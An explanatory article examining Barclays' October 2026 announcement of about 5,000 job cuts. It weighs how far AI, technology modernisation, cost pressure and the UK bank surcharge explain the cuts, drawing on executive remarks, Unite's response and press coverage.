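# Barclays' 5,000 job cuts of October 2026 and the role of AI

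## What Barclays announced in October 2026

On 22 October 2026 the British bank Barclays said it was cutting about 5,000 jobs, roughly 5% of its workforce, during the year. The News International's *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as AI reshapes banking* (2026) summarised the bank's two reasons as a leaner organisation and efficiencies from artificial intelligence (AI). Barclays announced the cuts in its third-quarter results, alongside a 12% rise in pre-tax profit and, as Ingham noted in *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as it rolls out AI* (2026), a £500 million share buyback. The bank, its main trade union and outside analysts disagree about how far AI is the cause.

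Barclays is based in London and has five businesses. Barclays UK is the retail bank, which provides current accounts, savings, mortgages and credit cards to British households. The UK Corporate Bank lends to companies, and the Private Bank and Wealth Management division handles individuals' investments. The Investment Bank trades securities and advises on mergers and share sales. The US Consumer Bank provides cards, loans and deposits to more than 25 million customers and has no branches. Chief executive C. S. Venkatakrishnan and finance director Anna Cross explained the cuts to investors and reporters.

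Barclays employed about 93,000 people worldwide at the end of 2025, according to 杨 (2026), *巴克莱银行第三季度利润总额73.7亿英镑，不及市场预估*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. This is consistent with Venkatakrishnan's remarks on the 2025 results call, where he thanked "over 90,000" colleagues (Equibles, *Earnings Call Transcript*).

### The timetable

The cuts were under way well before October. Cross told investors about the spending behind them on the half-year call on 28 July, saying the bank would take additional "structural cost actions" later in the year (Barclays, *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). These are charges a company takes now, such as redundancy pay, to lower its costs in later years. Barclays had spent around £300 million a year on them in 2024 and 2025, but had booked only about £100 million in the first half of 2026. At the usual annual rate, that would have left about £200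 million for the second half. Cross added up to £300 million, bringing the second-half total to as much as £500 million, and said strong first-half profits would pay for it.

She expected a return of around 100% within 12 months, meaning that each pound charged in 2026 should cut the bank's 2027 costs by about a pound. She called the programme "a big operational lift". But she gave its size in pounds, and the number of jobs came out only with the third-quarter results.

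Barclays had used the phrase before. Cyprus Mail's *Barclays signals major cost cuts as margin pressure mounts* (2023) reported that the bank was "evaluating material structural cost actions" in October 2023. Fortune (2024) put the number of jobs it cut that year at 5,000, the same as in 2026.

The newspaper City AM gives the clearest dates for the 2026 round. *Barclays to axe 5,000 jobs in 2026 after banking on AI savings* (Norman, 2026) reports that the bank cut about 1,000 roles in the first half of the year and planned to cut the rest in the third and fourth quarters. That leaves about 4,000 cuts for July to December.

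By 22 October, at least a fifth of the jobs had already gone, and nearly four months of the half-year set aside for the rest had passed. Many readers will have thought the cuts were more sudden than that. Euronews' *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as it turns to AI* (2026), for instance, opened with the statement that Barclays would cut around 5,000 jobs by the end of 2026. Someone who read that on 22 October could easily conclude that 5,000 people would lose their jobs in the ten weeks before New Year.

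It is less clear how many of the 4,000 jobs were still to go on the day of the announcement. *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs in AI-led cost drive* (2026), a Reuters report in Business Standard, quotes Cross as telling reporters that 1,000 roles "have already gone", with the rest to follow by the end of the year. Taken literally, that would mean no cuts between the end of June and 22 October, and 4,000 in the ten weeks after. City AM's version is more likely to be right, because it dates the 1,000 and fits better with the £201 million of structural cost actions Barclays took in the third quarter. That charge does not prove that anyone had left by September, though. At most 4,000 jobs were still to go on 22 October, and probably fewer.

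The year-end date is also only a plan. *Barclays cuts 5,000 jobs as it leans on AI to lower costs* (2026), an article in the trade magazine Human Resources Director that draws on the bank's results slides, reports that the reductions remain subject to consultation. In Britain, employers must consult staff representatives before large-scale redundancies, and this collective consultation can change the number of redundancies or delay them. A bank may also count a role as cut when it decides to close it, which can be some time before the employee leaves the payroll.

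### The size of the cut

Five thousand out of 93,000 is 5.4%, which Barclays rounded to "about 5%". The 4,000 second-half cuts are 4.3% of the same workforce. Both percentages depend on the units used to count jobs and staff, and accounts of the announcement are unclear about those units in two ways.

Reuters and Human Resources Director write of "jobs", "roles" and "positions", but neither specifies whether the 5,000 are people or full-time equivalents (FTE). Two half-time workers make one FTE, so if Barclays is counting in FTE, more than 5,000 people could lose their jobs.

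Neither account makes clear whether the figure is also gross, counting every job the bank closes, or net, subtracting the jobs it creates over the same period. "Cutting 5,000 jobs" sounds gross. The difference could be considerable because parts of Barclays are growing. On the half-year call, Venkatakrishnan described an expanding branch network. He also said Barclays had completed its purchase of Best Egg, an American consumer lender, and expected to complete its purchase of GoHenry, which runs a money app for children, later in the year. Cross mentioned extra staff costs in wealth management, where the bank had launched a new advice service.

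Barclays could therefore close all 5,000 jobs and still have more than 88,000 staff at the end of 2026, so subtracting the cuts from 93,000 does not give a reliable year-end figure.

The same caution applies to the bank's "gross efficiency savings", which are the costs it has removed, before inflation and new spending are added back. In the second quarter of 2026, Barclays reported £200 million of these savings, yet its total costs were about £300 million higher than a year earlier, partly because it had set aside more for pay in the Investment Bank. Its income rose faster, by 16%, so its cost-to-income ratio (operating costs divided by income) improved from 59% to 54%. Cross told analysts that she is guided by this ratio and had set no target for absolute costs. The bank's statement that its measures will save more than £1.1 billion in 2027 is therefore not a promise to reduce its total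 costs by that amount.

### Which jobs, and where

Most of the job cuts in the second half of the year are in support functions, such as technology, operations, finance and human resources. These functions include the developers who write and maintain the bank's software. According to Norman, Venkatakrishnan described the posts as "operational and functional roles that service our business" and said they were spread across the bank.

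Barclays put the share of cuts in support functions at about 60%, but reports differ on which cuts that covers. Reuters applied it to the overall job cuts, which would make about 3,000 jobs. On the results call, Cross spoke of 60% of "the actions", which could cover the year or the half-year. Human Resources Director, citing the slides, reports that roughly 60% of the second-half cuts fall in support functions. This version is preferable because the slides are more exact, and it makes about 2,400 jobs out of 4,000.

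It also does not cover the first 1,000 cuts. The share for the whole year would be 48% if none of those were in support functions and 68% if all of them were. Reuters' 60% is within that range and may be about right for the year, but it does not follow from the slide.

Less is known about where the job cuts will be made. According to Human Resources Director, the BBC reported that they focus on the UK retail bank and that a significant share will fall in India, where Barclays does some of the back-office work for its British operations. The focus on UK retail does not mean that most of the people affected live in Britain, because staff in India who process paperwork for British account holders also work for the UK retail bank. Without a figure for India's share, it is impossible to work out how many British jobs are at stake.

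The emphasis on UK retail is also a little surprising after what Cross told analysts in July. Asked whether most of the second-half charge would fall on the UK businesses, she said she "wouldn't think of it as particularly skewed to the U.K.", since the money was for platforms and processes that every part of the bank uses. She promised a breakdown once the bank had one. The plan may have taken shape between July and October, or the money may be spread more evenly than the jobs. A charge of up to £500 million for some 4,000 jobs is as much as £125,000 a job, which seems a lot for redundancy pay in back-office work, some of it in India. The charge probably also covers other costs, which could fall anywhere in the group.

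### The point in dispute

These details don't explain why Barclays is cutting the jobs. Barclays titled the relevant slide "Structurally reducing the cost base to generate capacity for investment", which suggests that the cuts are partly meant to free money for other uses, including technology. The same presentation lists AI and a simpler organisation among the means of reducing costs. Cutting jobs to fund investment is different from cutting them because AI has made them unnecessary, although either could be reported as "AI job cuts".

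Cross said the support-function cuts included "fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive", but she did not say how many. Venkatakrishnan told reporters that not all of the cuts were due to AI, which he called "the icing on the cake, not the cake". Sharon Graham, the general secretary of the union Unite, accused the bank of using AI as an excuse to discard its workforce.

In the remarks the press reported, neither executive put a number on AI's share of the cuts. They and Graham agree that Barclays is cutting about 5,000 jobs, but they disagree about how many of those cuts are due to AI and how many Barclays would have made without it.

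## Barclays' case: technology brings the savings and AI adds to them

Barclays says it is cutting jobs because it has spent years replacing old computer systems and simplifying its processes, and now needs fewer people to run them. AI adds to the savings, but only where the bank has already done that work. Norman quotes Venkatakrishnan attributing the cuts to several years of investment in technology, which he said would continue.

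Barclays gave much the same explanation in its written results. According to *Barclays likely to cut about 5 pc of workforce in AI era* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, the results announcement attributed the lower cost base to "expected technology-enabled FTE reductions". That sentence does not mention AI. The term "FTE" also suggests that Barclays counts the 5,000 in full-time equivalents, which press reports of "jobs" and "roles" had left unclear.

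### Why the technology comes first

Large banks tend to run many systems that they built or bought at different times, and these often store the same information in different formats. Employees therefore have to copy details from one system to another, check that records match and deal with the cases that don't. A bank that replaces five such systems with one can eliminate much of that work, along with the work of maintaining four extra systems, without needing AI. An AI tool that drew on all five systems would encounter the same mismatched records, so the bank has a reason to fix them before it relies on AI.

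This seems to be the reasoning behind Venkatakrishnan's remarks. *Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs* (Mawson, 2026) lists standardised data, modernised infrastructure and simpler processes as the parts of the overhaul he described. *Indian American banker CS Venkatakrishnan leads Barclays’ AI push* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports his view that AI needs the right systems underneath to deliver its full benefits. He said the bank was already using AI in some places: "Where the infrastructure is modern, we've been applying it here."

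Barclays can also point to changes that don't obviously depend on AI. On the half-year call in July, Barclays (2026) told analysts that its UK Corporate Bank would move all its clients from five platforms to a single online portal during 2026. Clients were already handling 65% of their interactions themselves. In October, as Mawson reports, Cross said that better technology for customers had reduced call centre volumes by 10% in a year. Changes to branch staffing had also cut the number of employees per branch by about 10%.

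These reasons for needing fewer staff are believable, and some outside observers share the bank's view. Will Howlett, an analyst at the investment manager Quilter Cheviot, said that years of heavy technology spending were starting to reduce headcounts, according to *Human Resources Director*. *AI is coming for bankers* (Cameron, 2026) quotes Carsten Maple, a professor of cyber systems engineering at the University of Warwick, who thought the announcement showed that investment in AI was beginning to influence employment decisions in banking. But he said it would be a mistake to attribute all 5,000 cuts to AI, because Barclays was also reducing costs and modernising its technology more widely.

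Barclays' account has a weakness: it doesn't clearly distinguish AI from other technology. Cross also said that improved technology in the call centres had made staff more productive, and that technology could include AI tools. Some savings may be impossible to divide between the two. Suppose Barclays standardises its loan records, then uses AI to check them, and cuts ten jobs as a result. If both steps were necessary, the bank could attribute the cuts to either one.

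### "The icing on the cake"

Venkatakrishnan told reporters on a call that "AI is the icing on the cake, not the cake", according to Human Resources Director. In the fuller version that Mawson quotes, he first said that Barclays would "employ AI at scale", so he was not playing down the bank's ambitions for it. Human Resources Director also cites a BBC report that he said the infrastructure must come first and that not all of the cuts were due to AI.

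Only the last of these statements is about jobs, and it commits him to very little. "Not all" would still be true if AI accounted for 4,500 of the 5,000 cuts. The cake remark suggests a much smaller share, but it compares AI with the bank's other technology, so listeners have to guess how many of the job cuts are due to AI.

On the analyst call the same day, Cross described the support-function cuts as "including fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive". Of the two executives' reported remarks, this is the clearest statement that AI is behind some of the cuts.

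The two statements are consistent, because Venkatakrishnan was describing the whole programme and Cross one group of employees within it. AI could be the main reason for cutting developers and still a minor reason for the programme, as long as developers make up a fairly small part of the 5,000. Barclays has not said how many of the 5,000 are developers. AI may not be the only reason for cutting developers either, since a bank that goes from five platforms to one needs fewer people to maintain its systems.

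The two executives can easily be consistent because Barclays gave no number or range for the jobs lost to AI. The cake remark would fit 200 AI-related cuts and might just about fit 1,500.

### Reporters and investors

The difference in emphasis may reflect who was listening. Investors had reasons to welcome Cross's remark. Human Resources Director, citing the New York Times, notes that investors and economists are looking for evidence that AI can raise profits and productivity. Barclays also had bad news to offset that morning, because its profit had missed forecasts after a 19% drop in income from trading bonds, currencies and commodities. Reporters, however, were likely to ask whether the bank was replacing people with machines, and a chief executive whose answer will reach staff and unions has an incentive to play down AI's role.

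However, the bank doesn't seem to have kept the two messages separate. In a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, Cross told reporters, too, that developers were among the support staff affected, though it is unclear whether she gave them AI as the reason. Investors probably heard the cake remark as well, because Cameron attributes "AI at scale", a phrase from the same sentence, to the prepared speech for the analyst call, and EconoTimes' *Barclays Expects Workforce Reduction of About 5,000 in Cost Drive* (2026) includes the remark in its account of that call.

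Investors had reason to like the cake remark. Barclays was promising more than £1.1 billion of gross savings in 2027, and that promise is easier to believe if it relies on systems the bank has already replaced than if it relies on what AI might do that year. But the two executives' remarks probably differed more because of their subjects than because of their audiences.

### How the message changed during 2026

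Barclays had been linking AI to its cost plans since early in the year. *Barclays bets on AI to cut costs and boost returns*, an undated AI News article that appears to follow the bank's February investor update, reports that Barclays named AI among the technologies that would help it cut costs. The plan also included retiring some older systems. According to the article, these efficiencies were part of the bank's reason for raising its performance targets.

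In May, Venkatakrishnan said that the "fundamental impact" of AI was coming but that he didn't quite see it "yet", according to Norman (2026) in *Barclays and Natwest signal start of banking’s AI job squeeze*. Norman quotes only those fragments, so it is hard to tell whether Venkatakrishnan meant the effect on Barclays' own staff or on banking in general.

If he meant Barclays, the date of the remark supports the bank's account. Barclays made about 1,000 of the cuts between January and June, when, on this reading, AI had not yet had its fundamental impact. On 28 July, less than three months after the remark, the bank told investors that it would spend more on cutting costs. AI would have had to become far more useful to the bank in that time to be the main cause of the second-half cuts. Barclays could instead have planned the cuts around what it expected AI to do later, but neither executive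 is on record as giving that reason.

Venkatakrishnan did not mention AI in his opening remarks on the July call. He told analysts that Barclays' businesses were "now revolving around technology" and that he wanted to build them on standardised foundations, with modern methods and harmonised systems. His explanation in October included AI but had otherwise hardly changed. Cameron reports that he spoke of "deep investments", of "modernizing" and of "harmonizing our systems".

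Norman writes that "the tone had switched" by the autumn. That is true of Cross's statement about developers, which gives AI as a current reason for cutting jobs. Venkatakrishnan's tone changed less. He said in October that AI "may have a more important role to play in the future", which is close to what he had said in May.

Barclays also appointed a new chief AI officer around the time of the announcement. Butcher (2026) reports in *Barclays’ new head of AI has already attracted an anonymous complaint* that the job went to Anita Tanna, who had been Venkatakrishnan's chief of staff since January 2024. Tanna wrote on LinkedIn that she would be "focused on accelerating adoption" of AI across the group. The appointment fits the bank's account reasonably well, because a company that wants to speed up adoption presumably thinks much of the work remains to be done. It also suggests that Venkatakrishnan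 did not mean "icing" to imply that AI was unimportant.

### How the press reported it

Many headline writers gave AI a larger role than either executive had. Collins (2026), in *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs while handing work over to AI*, went furthest, with a summary that called AI "to blame for even more job cuts in 2026". The full headline also quoted the cake remark, which comes close to denying the headline's own claim about AI. Business Standard's headline called the programme an "AI-led cost drive". Euronews said Barclays was cutting jobs "as it turns to AI to improve efficiency".

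Some headlines used "as" or "while", which suggest a cause without quite stating one. But Mawson put the icing remark in her headline, and EconoTimes left AI out of its headline.

Some of the changes came in the articles themselves. In the Business Standard version, Reuters added its own comment after Cross's figure for support functions, calling it one of the clearest signs yet from a big bank that AI is enabling firms to employ fewer people in such roles. The comment is fair for developers, given what Cross told analysts. But her 60% also covers other support staff, and she did not give AI as the reason for cutting them.

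In Cameron's account, 60% of the cuts would be in support functions, "meaning" fewer developers, where Cross had said "including". Cameron's wording implies that developers make up the whole 60% and that AI is the reason for about 3,000 of the 5,000 cuts. Cross's statement does not support that reading.

The most serious conflict is between two articles by the same journalist. On 22 October, Norman quoted Venkatakrishnan as attributing the cuts to years of investment in technology. On 3 November, Norman wrote that Venkatakrishnan had said AI was driving the "bulk of efficiency gains". If the second version is right, AI is the main source of the savings, and the bank's account that it only adds to them is wrong.

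In an article of 22 October, Chowdhury reports that Venkatakrishnan attributed the efficiency gains to several years of investment in technology, and then quotes him as saying that AI has "an important role to play" and may have a more important one in future. Norman uses the same quotation in an article from November, directly after the words about the "bulk of efficiency gains". The two journalists therefore seem to be describing the same part of his remarks, but they disagree about what he credited with the gains.

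Chowdhury's version is much more likely to be right. It agrees with the longer quotation that Norman published on the day, and with the cake remark, which the November article repeats a sentence later. It would also be odd to say that AI "may" become more important if it were already producing most of the gains. Venkatakrishnan may well have said that the bulk of the gains came from technology investment, with Norman later applying the phrase to AI by mistake. This can't be settled without a transcript of the call with reporters, but the November article is too weak to support the claim that Barclays credited AI with most of its savings.

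## Unite's case that AI is an excuse, and the political response

Unite, the main trade union at Barclays, condemned the cuts on the day the bank announced them. Its general secretary, Sharon Graham, accused the bank of "using AI as an excuse" to get rid of loyal staff, according to a BBC report cited by Human Resources Director. She said employers should focus on improving workers' skills to keep them employed as technology changes the workplace. 凤凰网's *巴克莱宣布裁员5000人，英国工会斥其以AI为借口抛弃员工* (2026), an article by the Chinese news agency Cailian Press, adds that she considered the bank's approach short-sighted and hasty.

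Graham may have used "excuse" to mean that AI has little to do with the cuts, and that Barclays mentions it to make ordinary cost-cutting sound unavoidable. Or she may have meant that AI is changing the work, but that this doesn't justify dismissing the people who do it. Her remark about skills fits the second meaning better, since people wouldn't need new skills if AI weren't changing their jobs, but she may well have meant both.

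If she meant the first, the union and the bank disagree less than they appear to. Venkatakrishnan also said that AI was not behind all the cuts, and a company using AI to hide cost-cutting would have little reason to let its chief executive call AI the icing on the cake. Graham's accusation fits Cross's remarks better. Cross gave AI as a reason for employing fewer developers, and 凤凰网 reports that she linked the second-half restructuring to both a simpler organisation and the effects of AI.

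Barclays also had a motive for the cuts that was unrelated to AI. According to 凤凰网, the bank had reported higher spending than expected earlier in the year, and investors were unhappy about the costs in its half-year results even though it had launched a new savings plan in February. This supports Graham's first meaning, because a bank under such pressure would look for jobs to cut whether or not AI could do the work.

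Her accusation alone is weak evidence about AI, however, because Unite has objected just as strongly to earlier cuts at Barclays, including cuts that the bank explained without mentioning AI.

### Profits, shareholders and retraining

If Graham meant that AI doesn't justify the dismissals, her argument also relies on the premises that Barclays can afford to keep its staff, is choosing to reward shareholders instead, and could retrain the people whose jobs are changing.

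The 2026 remarks that Human Resources Director and 凤凰网 report cover only the last of these. Graham made the argument about profit in November 2023, when Unite said the bank was cutting 900 jobs in Britain. The Irish News (2023) quoted her saying Barclays was "disgracefully cutting jobs to further boost its massive profits". The bank replied that it was simplifying the business, improving service and aiming to "deliver higher returns". It also said it was removing management layers and improving its "technology and automation capabilities".

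Nothing in that reply contradicted the claim that Barclays could afford the staff. It more or less matched Graham's description of the motive, since "higher returns" means more profit on the money shareholders have invested. The two sides disagreed about whether higher returns were a good enough reason to cut jobs.

Unite could make the same argument in 2026, when Barclays announced the cuts alongside a rise in profit and a share buyback. The bank also planned its savings and its payments to shareholders together. *Barclays profit up 31% to £3.3bn as TUC demands 35% bank surcharge* (Young, 2026) reports that the targets it set in February include about £2 billion of cost savings and more than £15 billion for shareholders by the end of 2028.

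Barclays came closest to replying in 2026 with the title of its results slide, which presents lower costs as a way to "generate capacity for investment". That is a partial answer at best. Some of the savings may well pay for new technology or services, but Barclays is also buying back its own shares, so it could have found money for investment elsewhere.

The bank's profits do not prove Unite's case either, because a profitable company can have jobs it no longer needs, for instance after replacing the old systems that people in those jobs maintained. But the profits do show that Barclays could have afforded to retrain people, or to reduce its workforce more slowly as people left.

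To argue for retraining, Unite can cite comments that Vim Maru, the chief executive of Barclays UK, made to the magazine Business Matters in April 2026. Ingham reports that Maru was cautious about AI's effect on the workforce and compared it with the introduction of cash machines, after which, he said, banks redeployed staff rather than making them redundant. Six months later Barclays announced 5,000 job cuts, with a focus on the business he runs. Maru does not seem to have promised anything, but his comparison suggests that he thought redeployment was a realistic response to new technology. Whether it would work for the jobs Barclays is cutting now depends on what those employees can do and which vacancies the bank has.

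### What Unite can negotiate

凤凰网 reported that Unite said after the announcement that it was in urgent and frank talks with Barclays. The article does not give the union's demands, but those it made in earlier rounds are a reasonable guide.

In 2023, Unite asked the bank to avoid all compulsory redundancies and redeploy staff from the affected businesses, as reported in City AM's *Barclays planning 900 layoffs in Britain to cut costs, union claims*. Ten years earlier, when Barclays planned to cut 1,700 jobs, Unite called the decision a "colossal mistake" in a statement published by PoliticsHome. The union said it had already won Barclays' agreement to open a voluntary redundancy register, set up training grants for those leaving, and compensate staff who volunteered to work fewer hours. It was still seeking a guarantee of no compulsory redundancies after the voluntary stage.

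Most of these concessions affected who left and on what terms. A voluntary register lets someone who wants to go take the place of someone who doesn't, and a training grant helps a person find work elsewhere. Of the three, only the payments for shorter hours could have reduced the number of job losses at Barclays. If the 2026 talks follow the same pattern, Unite may spare many of its members compulsory redundancy without reducing the total number of cuts by much.

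Unite was already disputing the bank's explanations in 2013, well before banks were using the kind of AI at issue now. In its statement that year, the union said it was challenging the view that customers prefer machines to staff.

Unite represents workers in Britain and Ireland, so it also can't bargain for staff in India, where the BBC expects a significant share of the cuts. In the 2023 round, roughly a quarter of the 5,000 job cuts affected UK employees, according to HRreview's *Barclays slashes 5,000 jobs*. The same share would be about 1,250 people in 2026, but the British share could be higher this time because the current round focuses on UK retail banking.

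### Ministers, MPs and the TUC

Human Resources Director and 凤凰网 both quote Graham on the cuts, but neither quotes a minister, an MP or the Trades Union Congress, the federation that most large British unions belong to. The political argument about banks that autumn was mainly about tax.

John Healey, chancellor since July, gave his Budget speech on 28 October, six days after the Barclays announcement. He praised Britain's banks in general for the tax they pay and for "the jobs, industry and investment they support", according to BDO's *How will the 2026 Budget affect your plans?* (2026). In the same speech, he announced that he would double an extra tax on their profits.

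Financial News' *Treasury Committee presses HM Treasury over early Bloomberg report on bank surcharge* (2026) reports that the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury, asked how the news agency Bloomberg could report the tax increase before Healey announced it. Her question was about a possible leak, not the job cuts.

The TUC's general secretary, Paul Nowak, had singled out Barclays on 28 July, when the bank published its half-year results. Young reports that he said big banks like Barclays were "raking it in while working people and local businesses are struggling". Nowak wanted the government to tax the profits and use the money to lower energy bills, whereas Graham, starting from the same premise in 2023, had wanted the bank to keep its staff. Nowak spoke nearly three months before Barclays gave the number of jobs it was cutting,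 so he was not responding to the cuts.

### How the bank surcharge works

Nowak wanted to raise the bank surcharge, a tax that banks pay on their profits in addition to corporation tax. *Amendments to the surcharge on banking companies* (2021), a government policy paper, explains that a bank calculates its surcharge profits in much the same way as its profits for corporation tax, but without some of the usual reliefs. Each banking group pays the surcharge only on profits above an allowance.

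Until April 2023, the rate was 8% and the allowance £25 million. The Conservative government then cut the rate to 3% and raised the allowance to £100 million. According to HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), the rate will rise to 6% on 1 January 2027 and stay there until 31 March 2028.

A banking group with £1.1 billion of profits that count for the surcharge pays 3% on £1 billion of them, after the £100 million allowance, or £30 million a year. At 6% it will pay £60 million. Its combined rate on profits above the allowance, including corporation tax at 25%, rises from 28% to 31%.

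Young reports that the TUC had wanted a surcharge of up to 35%, which would cost the same group £350 million a year and bring its combined rate to 60%. Banks had feared a return to 8%, according to *Healey blinked on bank tax, but mortgages, savings and pensions will feel it* (Green, 2026). Healey chose 6%. The campaign group Positive Money, which had also called for higher taxes on banks, still welcomed the decision in *Big win in Budget 2026* (2026).

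The government expects the increase to raise £305 million in the 2026–27 financial year, £950 million in 2027–28 and £220 million in 2028–29 (EconoTimes, *U.K. to Double Bank Corporation Tax Surcharge to 6% for 15 Months*, 2026). That is nearly £1.5 billion from the whole industry. Healey said the money would "pay for immediate support on energy bills" (Ingham, *Healey extends energy VAT cut and raises bank surcharge in Budget*, 2026).

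### The industry's argument about lending and jobs

Banks say that higher taxes on them reduce lending and employment. A bank has to fund part of every loan with its own capital, which comes from shareholders and from profits it has kept. Banks argue that a tax on profits leaves them with less to keep, so in time they may lend less. They also argue that international banks can choose where to expand, and will prefer to add jobs in countries that tax them less.

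The day after the Budget, David Postings, who leads the trade body UK Finance, argued that taxing banks more was the wrong way to encourage growth or make Britain more competitive (Postings, 2026, *UK Finance chief*). William Chalmers, the finance chief of Lloyds Banking Group, called the increase "unhelpful" for the government's growth ambitions (Norman, 2026, *Why the City isn't buying a 'time-limited' bank tax hike*).

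Venkatakrishnan had been making similar arguments for more than a year. In September 2025, before the previous chancellor's Budget, he warned that higher taxes on banks would mean fewer jobs, according to Ingham. In July 2026 he told reporters that the sector already paid "the highest rate of tax globally" and said he hoped the government would take banks' support for lending and growth into account.

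The argument is plausible for a large and lasting tax but less convincing for this one. A bank that can afford to buy back its shares isn't currently short of capital to lend. The increase is also due to end after 15 months, and Postings accepted that the time limit gives banks some reassurance.

He and others doubt, with some reason, that the surcharge will end on time. Norman points to the energy profits levy, a tax on oil and gas companies that the government introduced in 2022 and planned to end in December 2025. Ministers later extended it to 2028 and then to 2030. The Budget document promises that the surcharge will have a time limit in law and will not be extended, but a later chancellor could change the law.

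It is also unclear who would bear the cost. Green expects it to reach households through mortgages, savings and pensions. If banks pass it on to customers, they have less to recover by cutting jobs. They could also pass it on to shareholders through lower dividends and buybacks.

### Did the tax play a part in the cuts?

The timing raises the suspicion that the announcement was linked to an expected rise in bank taxes. Barclays announced the cuts six days before the Budget, and Ingham notes that the press had reported the week before that Healey would raise taxes on lenders. The bank's leaders therefore had good reason to expect an increase when they spoke on 22 October, and their chief executive had already said that higher bank taxes would cost jobs.

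The plan predates the tax rise, though. Barclays set its savings targets in February, five months before Healey became chancellor, and had cut about 1,000 of the jobs by the end of June. On 28 July, also well before the Budget, Cross told investors about the extra restructuring spending.

Tax is harder to rule out as a motive in July than in February. Healey had taken office on 20 July, and on the day Cross announced the extra spending, reporters were already asking Venkatakrishnan whether the new government might tax banks more. Barclays could have enlarged the programme partly because it expected a higher tax bill. But Cross said at the time that strong first-half profits had left room for the spending, and neither Human Resources Director nor 凤凰网 reports tax among the reasons for the October cuts.

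Barclays' record gives little support to the idea that tax drives its job cuts. After Venkatakrishnan's warning in September 2025, the government left the surcharge unchanged in that November's Budget, as reported in City AM's *Natwest and Lloyds shares soar after escaping Budget tax raid*, but Barclays still began cutting jobs within months. It also cut 5,000 jobs in 2023, the year the surcharge fell from 8% to 3%. The main rate of corporation tax rose from 19% to 25% on the same day, so the combined rate went up from 27% to 28%, but an increase of one percentage point is a poor explanation for 5,000 job cuts.

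The sums also make tax an unlikely main cause. Barclays made £8.4 billion before tax in the first nine months of 2026, or about £11 billion at an annual rate. An extra 3% of that is roughly £340 million, and the real cost should be well below this because the surcharge doesn't apply to all of the bank's worldwide profits. Barclays expects its efficiency measures to save more than £1.1 billion in 2027, over three times the £340 million estimate.

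The surcharge also does not affect the cost-to-income ratio that Cross said guides her, because a tax on profits is not an operating cost. It does reduce the profit left for shareholders, so the bank might still want to make up the difference. But permanent job cuts are an odd response to a 15-month tax, unless Barclays shares the industry's doubts about the end date.

The tax increase even gave Barclays a small reason to delay the cuts until 2027. Redundancy costs normally reduce taxable profit, so each pound of them saves 3p of surcharge in 2026 and would save 6p in 2027. On a charge of £500 million, the difference is at most £15 million, too little to determine the timing.

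Barclays' reporting schedule explains the date of the announcement more simply than the idea that the bank planned the cuts for its own reasons but timed them to put pressure on Healey. Barclays publishes its third-quarter results in late October, and Ingham notes that British banks were due to report on both sides of the Budget. If Venkatakrishnan had wanted to use the cuts as a warning about tax, he would probably have cited tax as a reason for them, as he had been willing to do in 2025. Instead, he told reporters that they came from years of investment in technology.

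## The case that AI has begun to replace bank staff

Barclays' chief executive, Venkatakrishnan, called AI the icing on the cake, and Graham called it an excuse. Some observers think AI matters more than either of them suggested, and see the Barclays cuts as an early sign that it is taking over bank work on a large scale.

Norman made this case on 3 November, after the big British banks had published their third-quarter results. He wrote that the results suggested AI had begun to "eat away at the sector's headcount". He had been less sure in June, when he wrote in *From mild to wild* that some job losses were beyond doubt but that there was little agreement on when they would come. He also described a leading banker who insisted to a table of journalists that AI was having no material effect.

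His evidence for the change is thin. It includes the remark about the "bulk of efficiency gains", which he probably misreported, and job cuts at NatWest, about a quarter of which came from the sale of a business.

Barclays' own quarterly report is better evidence. Chapman (2026), in *Barclays is latest to redirect spending toward AI*, quotes the report as saying that the bank is seeking "organisational simplification and technology change efficiency driven by AI". Banks often use "change" for projects that build or alter their systems, rather than the daily work of running them. The phrase therefore probably means that AI is making software projects cheaper, which matches what Cross said about developers. "Driven by AI" is less likely to apply to the simpler organisation as well.

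That supports the view that AI is behind some of the cuts. The claim that AI is starting to replace bank staff on a large scale relies on a more general argument about what bank employees do.

### From saved hours to fewer jobs

Much of the work in a bank is reading and writing documents, writing code and applying rules. An employee who checks a new business customer, for example, reads its registration papers, compares the owners' names with sanctions lists and writes a note on whether the bank can accept it. Tomasz Noetzel, an analyst at the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence, named these "know-your-customer" checks among the tasks vulnerable to AI in Fortune's *Wall Street job losses may top 200,000 as AI replaces roles* (2025).

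The American bank Citi said in 2024 that about 54% of banking jobs had a high potential for automation. The consultancy Accenture estimated that 39% of US bank employees' working time is exposed to automation and that AI could assist people during another 34%, according to Fintech News Singapore. These estimates describe what AI could do and don't predict how many jobs banks will cut, or when.

The case also depends on AI being good enough to do the work. Bill Borden, Microsoft's global head of financial services, thinks it already is for many routine tasks. *Microsoft boss says AI will reshape banking jobs* (Koopman, 2026) quotes him as saying that a layer of "repetitive, manual-type things" was going to "get eliminated". He was referring to the work of junior analysts, who spend hours reviewing data and preparing presentations and can now finish much sooner.

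City AM published Borden's comments on the day Barclays announced the cuts, but he had made them the day before, at a Microsoft conference in London. He was talking about banking in general, not the 5,000 jobs.

Microsoft sells AI to businesses, so Borden has an interest in telling banks that it saves labour. He also has an interest in reassuring them, because a bank may hesitate to buy a product known for putting people out of work. He said that AI saves labour, but also that it could create new roles and that its effect on employment would depend on how banks adapted and trained their staff.

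Maple, the Warwick professor, told Cameron that more skilled work such as software development and analysis was also "being increasingly automated", and that it made more sense to ask which activities AI can do than to assume that seniority protects anyone. His view is consistent with Barclays' programme, which includes developers.

The time AI saves reduces jobs only if the bank decides to employ fewer people. Suppose a team of 20 people reviews loan applications and AI saves each of them a fifth of the working week. That frees the equivalent of four employees. The bank could use the time to review applications faster, check them more carefully or give the team extra work, but a manager with a cost target may well cut four jobs.

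Barclays has such a target, and large banks have few ways to save that much without cutting staff costs. eFinancialCareers' *Morgan Stanley thinks European banks are full of old staff* reports that staff made up 61% of European banks' costs last year, up from 57% in 2018.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that time saved by AI leads to job cuts. A bank can instead give staff more valuable work, as Borden suggested when he asked "what higher-value work can that analyst do". Jobs are also harder to cut when the savings are scattered. If AI saves a fifth of the week for each of 20 people in different roles, the bank has to reorganise their work before it can do without any of them.

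### The forecasts

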